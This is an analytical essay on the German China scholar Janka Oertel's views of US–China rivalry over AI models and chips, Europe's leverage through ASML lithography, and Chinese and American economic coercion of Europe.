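# Janka Oertel on US–China competition in AI and chips and Europe's strategic position

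## Who Janka Oertel is and how the contest over chips and AI reaches Europe

Janka Oertel is a German political scientist who studies China and what its rise means for Europe. She works at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices in several European capitals, and ran its Asia programme for almost six years, until late 2025. According to her ECFR staff profile, *Janka Oertel*, she is now a distinguished policy fellow and leads DARE, a three-year project on European competitiveness and the shift to clean technology. She came to ECFR from the Berlin office of the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation for transatlantic relations, where she covered China policy, emerging technologies and security in East Asia. She has testified before the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the German parliament.

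The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI models and the chips that run them. Europe builds few of either, but it makes a machine that everyone currently needs to produce the most advanced chips at scale, so both powers have a reason to pressure Europe.

Oertel has written at length about 5G networks, connected devices, clean technology, rare earths and supply chains, but she has only touched on chips and AI. Her ECFR page, *The end of Germany's China illusion with Janka Oertel*, has dozens of entries, and the only one about semiconductors is a podcast from 2022. AI is one of several themes in the University of Marburg's *The Idea of China* (2024), a notice of the book of that name, which she wrote with her ECFR colleagues Alicja Bachulska and Mark Leonard. The book draws on more than 100 interviews with Chinese thinkers, and its discussion of AI is about Chinese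 debates. Readers have to infer most of Oertel's view of frontier models or chip design from her general argument about dependence, and such inferences deserve less weight than her own words on subjects such as Huawei.

### The argument of "Ende der China-Illusion"

That general argument is easiest to find in *Ende der China-Illusion* ("The End of the China Illusion"), which Piper published in August 2023. The illusion is a set of comfortable beliefs that, in Oertel's account, Germans hold about China. *Can Germany Find a Better China Strategy?* (Laha, 2025) lists the five beliefs, all of which Oertel thinks are wrong: the Communist Party offers stability, its leaders are happy to come second to the United States, its army has no global ambitions, China is a partner on climate, and it does not care about Europe's alliance with America.

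Oertel's analysis starts with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Janka Oertel on "The End of the China Illusion" (Part 1)*, an interview on the podcast Democracy in Question? from the day her book came out, she said that Western observers had overestimated how much the Party needs to deliver prosperity, and that Xi Jinping will give up growth for political control. As an example, she said Xi was willing to stop a stock market listing and wipe out billions in value because he saw private tech fortunes as rival centres of power.

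*Janka Oertel*, Krause's (2024) review in the German journal *Sirius*, summarises the part of Oertel's argument that matters most for chips. She argues that China under Xi has systematically tried to free itself from dependence on other countries while making them dependent on China, because its leaders believe that only this gives them control over others. In the interview, Oertel contrasted this with de-risking, the European policy of reducing dangerous dependencies on China while continuing to trade with it. Yet the German government leaves de-risking to companies, which in her view should not decide what is good for Germany.

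She also thinks the sales German firms are afraid of losing are disappearing anyway. She expected China's economy to grow by 2 to 3 per cent and Europe's share of the market to shrink. China has since reported growth closer to 5 per cent, so her growth forecast looks too pessimistic, at least if the official figures are right.

Some readers who share her view of Beijing still find her account of Germany's role thin. Fulda (2023), in *Ende der China-Illusion*, a review under the book's own title, accepts many of her recommendations but objects that she spreads the blame so widely that no one is held responsible. The book mentions Angela Merkel only three times, in passing, and never mentions Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who was twice Merkel's foreign minister. Fulda also notes that it leaves out the decline of the German solar industry after 2012 under subsidised Chinese competition, and wonders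 whether it is partly a manifesto, since Oertel had announced that she would run for the European Parliament for the Greens. These complaints about how she handles German history are fair, but they leave her claim about Beijing's strategy largely intact. Chips are a good test of that claim because in that industry China depended on the West, rather than the other way round.

### From design software to finished chip

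Training an AI model means doing an enormous number of simple calculations at once. Ordinary processors are slow at this, so developers use specialised chips. A decade ago, a handful was enough to train a leading model. Somala and Bye (2026) point out in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it now takes tens of thousands. A country that can neither buy nor make such chips in quantity will struggle to train frontier models, however good its researchers are.

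Most steps in making a chip are choke points, where so few suppliers control the step that they can stop everyone who depends on it. Engineers begin with design software, since nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens sell most of it. Companies such as Nvidia use this software to design their chips. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from the Dutch institute Clingendael, puts Nvidia's world market share as high as 84 per cent. This is partly because of CUDA, the Nvidia technology that lets programmers use graphics chips for other kinds of parallel computing.

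Nvidia has no factories for these chips. It sends the design to a contract manufacturer called a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan. By Clingendael's figures, TSMC has around 60 per cent of the market and more than 90 per cent for the most advanced chips. Foundries print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the pattern with light. Shorter wavelengths produce finer patterns, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, but Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with it in the older deep ultraviolet technology.

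China holds the choke point in raw materials. *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies (Teer, 2025), puts China's share of world production at 98 per cent for gallium and 94 per cent for germanium. Both elements are used in some kinds of semiconductor, and Beijing controls their export.

Europe's strength in this contest is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which ASML assembles. German suppliers make two of the parts that are hardest to build. Trumpf makes the laser that hits droplets of tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide this light to the wafer. Teer estimates that manufacturers use ASML machines, including older models, to make roughly 90 per cent of all semiconductors.

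Elsewhere in chips and AI, Europe mostly buys from foreign companies. No European company makes leading-edge chips or sells an AI chip that seriously competes with Nvidia's, and European businesses rent most of their cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The EU's Chips Act has helped consortia of European firms bring chipmaking to Europe, though Clingendael notes that these consortia often include TSMC for its expertise.

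In the 2023 interview, Oertel discussed European chipmaking in terms of which countries get the factories. She asked whether money for plants in Germany might do more good in Poland or in Lithuania, which badly wanted a plant. Germany can afford this kind of de-risking and other EU members cannot, so she worried that it would weaken Europe. Her argument was about cohesion within the EU and did not address which chips Europe should make.

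### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed extensive export controls on the chip trade with China. An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a license for it. Earlier American measures had mostly targeted individual companies, above all Huawei, whereas Biden's applied to China in general. By the end of Biden's term, Teer writes, they blocked AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, advanced memory chips, lithography and other chipmaking equipment, and design software. The combination matters because if Washington had banned only the chips, China could have bought the machines and made its own.

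The official reason was national security. American officials feared that a lead in AI would help the Chinese military close the gap with the US military, particularly around Taiwan. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. The Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls in 2023.

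Oertel took up the subject within weeks. On 16 November 2022 she recorded ECFR's podcast episode *The global race for semiconductor hegemony* (2022) with Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, and Andrew Small of the German Marshall Fund. ECFR's description of the episode lists three questions: how chips decide power in geopolitical competition, what role Taiwan's lead in chip production plays in tensions with China, and how far Europe will align with American policy on China. The description includes no answers from Oertel or either guest.

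Oertel gave her own view of technology controls in the summer 2023 interview. She called the American assessment very realistic and said that it was "not about keeping China down". For her, the question was whether a country wants to contribute its own technology to a development that could hurt it. She added that Europeans who keep exporting should at least consider how this affects their partners in Asia.

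The remark about keeping China down is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's formula, since keeping as large a lead as possible means keeping the other side behind. Clingendael describes the controls as a tool to slow China's progress in AI, in addition to their military purpose. Oertel's question about contributing one's own technology is valid whether or not the remark is right.

### China's answer

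Beijing responded by speeding up its existing push for self-reliance in chips. Its industrial plan Made in China 2025 had set that goal years before the controls, and DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) reports that the government has since put hundreds of billions of dollars into domestic production. The order of events fits Oertel's claim that China under Xi wants to shed foreign dependence whatever others do, though applying her general claim to chips is an inference.

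The money has helped Chinese firms win about 30 per cent of the world market for legacy chips, the older types used in cars and industrial equipment. Huawei's latest phones run on more advanced Chinese-made processors of the 7-nanometre class, but TSMC was selling that generation of chip in 2018. Tim Rühlig of the EU Institute for Security Studies told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up.

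The controls also hurt American firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before them. By the time President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips, led by Huawei's, according to the agency's report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang has an obvious interest in blaming the controls. Still, Beijing is steering buyers away from better chips that it could have, giving up performance for independence, as one would expect from Oertel's account of Xi.

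### Where the gap stands in late 2026

China is far behind the United States in chips. Somala and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compare the total computing power that Huawei and Nvidia will produce in 2026. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will also make about 1.5 million chips, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. That gives Huawei roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power, and Somala and Bye put it about four years behind.

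They expect it to stay there until 2030. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. They doubt that Chinese substitutes will arrive before 2030. To compensate, Huawei is making bigger chips, building systems that link 8,192 of them, and planning to eventually stack layers of circuitry. Nvidia is expected to start stacking two years before Huawei.

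Before Washington tightened its restrictions in November 2026, American AI models were three to six months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. Oertel was right about models in 2023, when she named AI among the fields in which she did not think the Chinese system had run out of options.

China is four years behind the United States in chips but only months behind in AI. Parekh's explanation, that Chinese companies had been relying on American technology all along, is the most likely one. They used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres just outside China, and trained their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes the growing sophistication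 of distillation.

In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against all of these routes. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips through third countries. Data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China now need a licence for the chips they use (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It took effect on 19 November.

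In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the technology gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that China could lag by up to nine months, and Parekh gave the same figure. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These are all predictions, since the rule is a few weeks old, and it will probably take until well into 2027 to see what Chinese developers can train without the rented chips.

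*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes optimistic analysts who expect the curbs to speed up the move to domestic chips, at least for running existing models. That is plausible, since running a model is less demanding on hardware than training one. But one of the same analysts, Xiang Ligang, concedes that the performance gap in models could last for quite some time, and names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. ASML builds those machines in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government has withheld a licence to export them to China since 2019.

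## How dependence on China becomes power over Europe

Europe depends on China in most of the industries Oertel has studied, apart from lithography, where China needs something that only Europe makes. In her account, Beijing keeps foreign rivals out of a market at home, Chinese firms grow large there, and they then sell abroad at prices that others cannot match. Once enough competitors have given up, buyers have no other supplier and Beijing can threaten to cut them off. The early steps come from a 2021 paper she co-wrote, and the last one mostly from her work in 2025, when Beijing used this power on a large scale.

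### Growing up without foreign rivals

In *Home advantage*, Kratz and Oertel (2021) describe a "protected home market advantage". This is the scale and profit that Chinese firms gain at home, where China restricts foreign rivals, and then use to compete abroad. Some restrictions are formal, such as bans on foreign firms in social media and publishing. Others are harder to prove. For example, state buyers may favour domestic suppliers, or officials may delay a foreign company's permits.

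In telecoms, the Chinese government informally told state-owned operators to give at least 70 per cent of their 4G orders to Huawei and ZTE. China had half of the world's 4G base stations, so this guaranteed the two companies an enormous market. Huawei could spread its development costs over far more units than its rivals and put the profits into research. Chinese vendors then charged roughly 10 to 30 per cent less than competitors on world markets, with help from subsidies and export credits. Huawei's share of global revenue rose from about 20 per cent in 2014 to 31 per cent in mid-2020. The shift was more extreme in solar power, where China's share of the world's cell production rose from a third to 76 per cent within a decade. By 2019, Europe's share was 0.2 per cent.

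Kratz and Oertel limit the claim to sectors where barriers keep foreigners out and costs fall with volume. They warn against blaming China for all of Europe's competitive problems. Even where both conditions hold, Chinese firms do not always win. In wind power, for example, Mathis (2026) reports in *Chinese Wind Turbine Makers Mull Partners to Break Into Europe* that all major projects in western Europe still buy turbines from local manufacturers such as Vestas. Politics is part of the reason, since Britain blocked a £1.5 billion factory that China's Ming Yang wanted to build in Scotland.

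The 2021 paper does not discuss AI chips, but it predicts that China's large and mostly closed digital markets will become a new challenge. Its reasoning seems to apply quite well to chips. By steering Chinese buyers towards Huawei's AI chips, Beijing is giving the company the kind of captive market it had in 4G. This comparison is an inference, and one important difference is that export controls limit how many good chips Huawei's manufacturer can make, so Huawei cannot yet use those orders to scale up production.

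### The second China shock

In 2021 Kratz and Oertel named cars as an industry in which foreign brands still dominated the Chinese market despite the barriers. By 2025 they no longer did. ECFR's *Electric shock*, which Oertel wrote with Jakub Jakóbowski of the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reports that foreign carmakers' share of the Chinese market fell from 53 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent by mid-2024.

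Jakóbowski and Oertel describe this as part of a second China shock. The first followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, when cheap Chinese consumer goods displaced factory jobs, particularly in the United States. Germany benefited because China bought German machines and cars. In the second, China exports advanced goods that compete directly with Germany's core industries.

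Jakóbowski and Oertel expected China to have the capacity to build 25 million electric and hybrid cars a year by the end of 2025, with domestic demand for about 15 million. They say this capacity exceeds the combined car production of Germany, Japan and the United States. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets China's capacity against the other countries' actual production. But China's capacity would still exceed its domestic demand by about 10 million cars a year, more than twice the roughly 4 million that Germany makes.

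A closed home market explains only part of this. German carmakers have produced in China since the 1980s, through joint ventures in which they had to share technology, and since 2019 they have made more cars there than in Germany. As *Electric shock* says, they fell behind because Beijing began subsidising electric cars in 2009 and built a complete supply chain for them, while the Germans stayed with combustion engines for too long.

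Tariffs may not solve the problem either, because Chinese companies can move final assembly into the EU. When Leapmotor started production in Poland, it imported complete kits of parts instead of buying from local suppliers. Jakóbowski and Oertel fear that central Europe will either lose its car industry or keep its factories but use them only to assemble Chinese components. In Slovakia, cars account for roughly half of industrial production.

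### The rare-earth restrictions of 2025

Rare earths are a group of metals used, among other things, in the strong permanent magnets inside electric motors. In April 2025, just after the United States announced steep new tariffs, China placed export controls on several medium and heavy rare earths and on related magnets. Foreign buyers could still get these goods, but only after Chinese officials approved a licence.

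In *Fighting Spirit*, a policy paper for St Antony's College, Oxford, Oertel (2025) calls the restrictions a "nuclear weapon". Carmakers, energy companies and the defence industry all use the materials, and she writes that licensing disrupted their production and raised their costs. A summary on her ECFR profile describes European factories as on the verge of shutting down. Europeans had known about the dependence for years but, in her account, saw it as a theoretical threat.

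Oertel also argues that the licensing process gives Beijing useful information. Applicants have to tell Chinese officials what they need and how they will use it. With enough applications, Beijing can work out which European companies rely on which parts, who their customers are, and where cutting off supply would do the most damage. Oertel calls this the basis for a "comprehensive database of economic intelligence". If she is right, each round of restrictions helps Beijing target the next one. She offers no evidence that Beijing has used the information this way, but officials there have probably considered it.

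It is less clear that Beijing was targeting Europe in April 2025. Oertel stresses that the controls came when Europe was especially vulnerable, because Washington looked likely to withdraw military aid from Ukraine. But they answered American tariffs and also hit India, so the harm to Europe may have been incidental. The effect on a factory that runs out of magnets is the same either way. The restrictions worked, at least against the United States, which in Oertel's view de-escalated its tariff war because of them.

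Beijing paused a further tightening in the autumn of 2025 but left most of the April rules in place. They were still a problem in September 2026, when the EU's trade commissioner and China's commerce minister discussed rare-earth controls again before talks in Beijing, according to Euractiv's *EU und China bereiten den Boden für den entscheidenden Besuch im Oktober vor*.

China can do something similar with chips. The European Policy Centre's *China is hollowing us out* treats the Nexperia affair as the same kind of coercion. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. When the Dutch government took control of it in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia chips from China, and carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The chips were simple and cheap, so a country can be years behind in advanced chips and still hold power over Europe through the older ones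 that go into every car.

More recent cases look more selective. Eastern Mirror's *Europe fails to act as cheap Chinese goods hit local industries* reports that Beijing cut off seven European defence contractors from dual-use (civilian and military) supplies because of Taiwan. This is weak evidence because the newspaper is summarising someone else's article. If the report is accurate, Beijing now picks out individual companies, a task that good supply-chain data would make easier.

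### Control over goods already sold

Beijing might also have power over equipment that Europeans have already installed. Governments first faced this question with 5G. A mobile network needs regular software updates, and a supplier that can update the equipment may also be able to copy data or shut down parts of the network. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence. Many European governments therefore treat Huawei as a high-risk vendor. This means they judge it unsafe for critical systems, even if its equipment is technically excellent, because a foreign government could compel it to act.

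In *Security recall*, an article for ECFR, Oertel calls the security challenge from Chinese electric vehicles "in many ways greater – and trickier to solve" than that of 5G. One can infer why from how the two technologies work. A government can order a country's handful of mobile operators to change supplier, but cars belong to millions of people, who drive them across borders and past military bases. The cars carry cameras and other sensors, and the manufacturer can change their software long after an inspector has approved them. When *Electric shock* came out, Britain had barred Chinese connected cars from some military sites but had no general rules for them.

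Oertel's most concrete remarks about AI also concern products like these. In *Fighting Spirit* she notes that Chinese AI already runs automated driving features in electric cars. She imagines a Europe that has given up competing and gradually adopts Chinese AI for hospital management, medical diagnosis and smart cities. She thinks this could happen if Europeans come to distrust American technology as much as Chinese technology and their own alternatives fail. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but it suggests that Chinese models' lag of some months behind American ones matters less for Europe than it seems to, because a hospital may well choose a slightly older model if it is cheap and works.

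ECFR's *How China could crash Europe's energy grid* gives the most detailed account of how this dependence could give China power over the electricity grid. ECFR takes no collective positions, so the article's argument is not necessarily Oertel's. The article is about inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Operators can usually program them remotely, update their software and switch them on or off. More than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity runs through inverters from Chinese companies. These companies charge 20 to 30 per cent less than European makers, partly because their home market is protected.

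For comparison, the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 began with the loss of 2.2 gigawatts, a hundredth of that capacity. The article does not blame China for the blackout and gives no case of a Chinese company switching off European inverters. The evidence here is therefore weaker than for rare earths, because Beijing has already restricted magnets but only might be able to order a remote shutdown.

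### What Beijing does in its own wind farms

Chinese utilities take this kind of risk seriously when the equipment is European. ECFR's *Secure and controllable*, a 2026 article also listed on Oertel's profile, opens with the Kangbao wind farm in Hebei province. In June 2025 a state-owned utility invited bids to replace the European control systems of 67 turbines there, although the turbines were neither broken nor outdated.

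Kangbao was not an isolated case. OSW's *Designed out* examined 1,686 procurement documents from the Chinese wind sector and found 293 procurements that called for replacing foreign technology or required Chinese technology in new wind farms. The affected farms have a capacity of about 42.4 gigawatts, more than all the wind power in Spain. The number of these procurements rose from 49 in 2024 to 108 in 2025. Most of the documents do not name the foreign supplier, but those that do list 15 companies that OSW classes as European, including Siemens and Vestas. The buyers mainly cite cybersecurity, supply risks and the need for control over critical infrastructure.

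OSW notes that a tender shows only what a utility wants to replace, and that the work may not have started. It considers 293 a minimum because Chinese platforms often delete older notices.

*Secure and controllable*, as the profile summarises it, concludes that Europe should treat Beijing's risk assessments as a guide to its own vulnerabilities. This assumes that the Chinese utilities mean what they say. They may also be using security as an excuse to favour domestic suppliers, as *Home advantage* would predict. In that case the tenders are good evidence of unequal market access and weaker evidence of technical danger. European manufacturers have an interest in the matter too. The head of Vestas, whose company would face less competition if Chinese suppliers were restricted, says in MarineLink's *Vestas CEO Calls For EU Crackdown on Chinese Software* (2026) that Europe should answer "no thank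 you" to Chinese components with software in critical infrastructure.

### Is China as strong as it looks?

Oertel believes Europeans overestimate China. In *Fighting Spirit*, she writes that the Chinese leadership is "actively pretending to be strong" and needs the rest of the world to believe in its success until that success is real.

AI is part of the story Beijing tells about China. *The Idea of China*, Oertel's book with Bachulska and Leonard, considers whether Chinese ideas about AI, global order and demographic change could become the country's next big export. Oertel wrote the chapter on progress. In *Fighting Spirit*, she cites it when she describes how the Party has moved on from the story of a weak and humiliated China to one that runs from ancient wisdom to modernity, with China as a leader in AI, development and green technology. This is how Beijing wants others to see Chinese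 AI, not evidence of how good it is.

Oertel counters this story with economic data. In 2024 the EU's GDP was $19.4 trillion and China's was $18.7 trillion. She prefers outside estimates that put China's growth that year at around 2 per cent, well below the official figure. The EU grew by 1 per cent. She also lists China's property crisis, local government debt and youth unemployment. In the first half of 2025, Chinese exports to the United States fell by more than 20 per cent while exports to Europe rose by roughly 10 per cent. She concludes that China badly needs European customers. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig (2026), in *China – A Fragile Power?*, also look at how Europe can use its economic leverage over Beijing.

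The GDP comparison is the weakest part of her case. It depends on the exchange rate, and China's currency is undervalued by an estimated 15 to 30 per cent, according to the article that Eastern Mirror summarises. Even at the lower end, a fair rate would put China's economy at about $21.5 trillion, well ahead of the EU's. More importantly, GDP is a poor measure of which country can coerce another. A country can stop a much larger economy's car factories if it controls the magnets they need. Oertel more or less concedes this when she writes that Beijing closed the power gap through its willingness to use coercive tools.

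Her trade figures can also be read as evidence of Europe's dependence on China. China needs Europe as a market, but German exports to China fell by almost 15 per cent in the same months, so Europe was buying more and selling less. The Centre for European Reform's *China shock 2.0* puts the growth in China's surplus with the EU at around 30 per cent a year. China supplies 98 per cent of the solar panels and 88 per cent of the lithium-ion batteries that Europe imports, according to figures from the organisation Loom, reported by DW. Many European customers would struggle to buy elsewhere.

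China also leads in many fields of technology. A 2026 report on the website of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an Australian tracker in which China leads in 66 of 74 technologies. The tracker measures research, which does not always turn into products, but in electric cars, batteries and solar panels it clearly has.

Oertel does not deny any of this. She calls China's advances real, and her claim that China is weaker than it looks holds up best for the things it still cannot make. In *Fighting Spirit* she writes that China now relies on other countries for far fewer critical goods than before, and she lists aircraft parts, semiconductors and specialised optical and laser equipment among those that remain. She does not mention ASML, Zeiss or Trumpf, but the last category fits what they sell. In the five-year plan it published in March 2026, Beijing aims for greater self-sufficiency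 in AI, including the hardware. If Epoch AI's researchers are right about lithography, though, China will need Europe for a few more years to make advanced chips.

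## Washington as partner and as source of pressure

As long as China cannot build its own EUV machines, the American effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking depends on a Dutch company. Washington therefore needs Europe's cooperation and has ways to force it. Oertel has argued for a joint approach to China since at least 2020, but she now trusts Washington much less.

### The bargain of 2020

Shortly after Joe Biden's election, Oertel and eight ECFR colleagues drew up a list of offers for the new president. In *A New Transatlantic Bargain* (Barnes-Dacey, Dennison and colleagues, 2020), they argued that Biden would want a Europe that could look after itself, because a weak one would distract the United States from its rivalry with China. Their proposals range from global health to the Middle East. Oertel ran ECFR's Asia programme, so she was probably most involved in the part on China.

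In that part, the ECFR brief proposes that Europe and the United States jointly finance infrastructure, including digital networks, for countries that might otherwise turn to China. They would also agree on technology standards and develop 6G together. Europe would offer more support on maritime security and in the Taiwan Strait. That part of the brief does not mention chips or export controls.

Oertel had sounded more worried in June of that year, when she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *The Chinese View of Strategic Competition with the United States*, Oertel (2020) called keeping an equal distance from both powers "neither feasible nor desirable" for Europe, but warned that American economic coercion of allies had led to "irritation and hedging impulses". She wanted Congress to make the government assess how its trade measures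 against China would affect European companies.

### Pressure she welcomed

By June 2023 relations with Washington had improved. In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Aligning transatlantic approaches on China*, Oertel (2023) found that American and European aims were converging, although she thought full alignment unlikely. She liked "de-risk and diversify" as a phrase both sides could use, but feared that without concrete policies it would become "a banner to hide behind for continued complacency".

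Oertel also wanted Washington to keep pressing Europe. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Aligning Transatlantic Approaches on China* (2023), she was amazed that Germany's national railway could still choose Huawei to build its IT infrastructure. The railway did not have to notify the authorities because the deal did not count as critical infrastructure. When Senator Tammy Duckworth asked how to make Europe take such risks seriously, Oertel replied that "a little nudge" from the United States had done no harm on 5G. A week later, she formally recommended that Washington keep up the pressure on digital infrastructure.

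Oertel does not object to American pressure as such, since on 5G Washington pushed European governments to do something she already wanted. The 2025 tariffs, by contrast, were aimed at Europe itself.

Oertel had less to say about chips. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the three witnesses about export controls, Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group answered first and the senator's time ran out. Barkin explained that each of the EU's 27 governments decides on its own exports, and doubted that anyone in Europe could have written the American rules of October 2022.

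A week later she addressed the subject more directly at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023). She said many Europeans saw the American chip controls as an attempt to "keep China down" and only rarely as a matter of national security, although this was slowly changing. In her podcast interview that summer, she herself rejected the "keep China down" interpretation.

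### Could Europe stay neutral over Taiwan?

At both hearings Oertel cited an April 2023 ECFR poll of 11 EU countries. On average, 62 per cent of respondents wanted to stay neutral in a conflict over Taiwan, while 23 per cent wanted to support the United States. Taiwan matters a great deal for AI because of its role in chipmaking.

Oertel replied that neutrality would be impossible, and joked that the pollsters should never have offered it as an answer. When Commissioner James Mann asked her to explain, she said that a war would hit Europe's economy immediately. Japan, South Korea and Singapore had joined the sanctions on Russia and would wonder why Europe was staying out of a crisis in their region. Staying out would also damage relations with the United States. With US forces busy in the Pacific, Europe would have to do more for its own defence.

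This shows that Europe could not escape the consequences of a war, but not that it would have to take sides, because a government can suffer enormous losses and still refuse to impose sanctions. Aaron Friedberg, who co-chaired the hearing, noticed the difference. He summed up the panel's view as being that terrible costs were unavoidable, whether or not "neutral" was the right word. Oertel's claim that opinion can change is better supported. In the same poll, 41 per cent favoured sanctions if China sent Russia weapons or ammunition, even at serious cost to Western economies.

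### How Washington moved the Dutch

The Dutch restrictions on ASML are the best test of how this partnership works for chips. They began with EUV machines. The first Trump administration lobbied the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping one to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and in 2019 the government let the export licence lapse.

After October 2022 the Biden administration wanted further export controls. Chipmakers can make surprisingly advanced chips with immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. SMIC has used them to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times. The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023, and the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls to parliament in March. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch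 licence to export its more advanced immersion machines.

In October 2023 Washington went further and claimed authority over two older immersion lithography models if they contained any American parts and were going to certain advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for them in September 2024, which at least returned the decision to the Dutch. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment.

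It is hard to say how much of this was coercion. The Dutch government cited national security, and it had real worries about Chinese military use. But it negotiated knowing that Washington could seriously damage ASML, which relies on American components and makes light sources in San Diego.

In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Oertel mentioned the Dutch decision mainly because she thought Beijing might retaliate. Retaliation could have become the first test of the anti-coercion instrument, an EU law that allows trade and investment countermeasures against a state that uses economic pressure to change EU policy. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules, Beijing announced export controls on gallium and germanium. The controls applied to buyers everywhere, which made them difficult to treat as an attack on the Netherlands.

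### Dual coercion

Oertel's view of Washington had changed by November 2025. In *Fighting Spirit*, she calls the United States "the biggest wild card" in Europe's relations with China. She writes that Europe now faces "dual coercion", meaning simultaneous economic and political pressure from the United States and China. American policy offers no "consistent shield" against Beijing, and its unpredictability makes matters worse.

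Oertel's explanation is mostly about Trump. In her account, he wants to rebalance trade with China and admires Xi, but seems indifferent to the technological side of the competition. He is also open to deals that benefit American firms, his allies or his own family. She describes the truce he and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025 as temporary and probably brittle. She thinks Trump has made a united transatlantic front, the Chinese leadership's worst case, much less likely.

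The case of the chipmaker Nexperia appears to be an example of what Oertel calls dual coercion, though applying her term here is an inference. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Nexperia's Chinese parent. Court documents in Amsterdam later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government took control of the company but denied that American pressure was behind the decision. After Beijing retaliated, Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year as part of its truce with Xi, but the Dutch dispute with Beijing over Nexperia continued.

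### What the H200 sales mean for allied restraint

In December 2025, a month after *Fighting Spirit* came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January 2026 and began deciding applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

This was a considerable concession. The H200 has the same processing power as the older H100 and more memory, which puts it well ahead of Huawei's flagship for 2026. The decision also fits what Oertel had just written about Trump's indifference to technology.

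The decision weakens the case for Dutch restraint. ASML gives up sales so that China cannot make advanced AI chips, but Washington then lets Nvidia sell China better chips than China can make itself. If these chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, as American officials told their allies in 2022, giving Washington a share of the revenue does not seem to make them safe.

A government could reasonably sell China chips to keep it dependent while withholding lithography machines, because chips wear out and become obsolete, whereas a machine can print new ones for decades. I find this only partly convincing as a description of American policy, because Nvidia's market share was not the reason Washington gave when it asked its allies to accept controls.

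Oertel also has a reason for European controls that does not depend on Washington. In *Fighting Spirit* she wants Europe to restrict exports of advanced technology because China works closely with Russia's arms industry. The H200 decision does not weaken that reason. European governments could also use it to justify keeping their own restrictions when an American president changes his mind. Trump has since done so at least in part, as the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips runs counter to the January decision.

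### The trade framework as an opening

Oertel still sees an opening for joint action in the trade framework that the EU and the United States agreed in the summer of 2025. It contains what she calls a nascent understanding to work together against China's market-distorting practices. She also hoped that the end of the tariff dispute would give European leaders time to deal with China. As she reads it, the framework frees the EU from insisting on World Trade Organization norms, so it can join Washington in harsh measures against China, but "with no illusions about Washington's trajectory".

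The joint statement of August 2025 partly supports Oertel's view. It mentions cooperation on export controls, investment screening and other countries' restrictions on critical minerals. But it also sets a tariff ceiling of 15 per cent on most European goods, much higher than before Trump's return, and says that the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The EU plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", and Washington will try to make the chip exports easier only after it does so.

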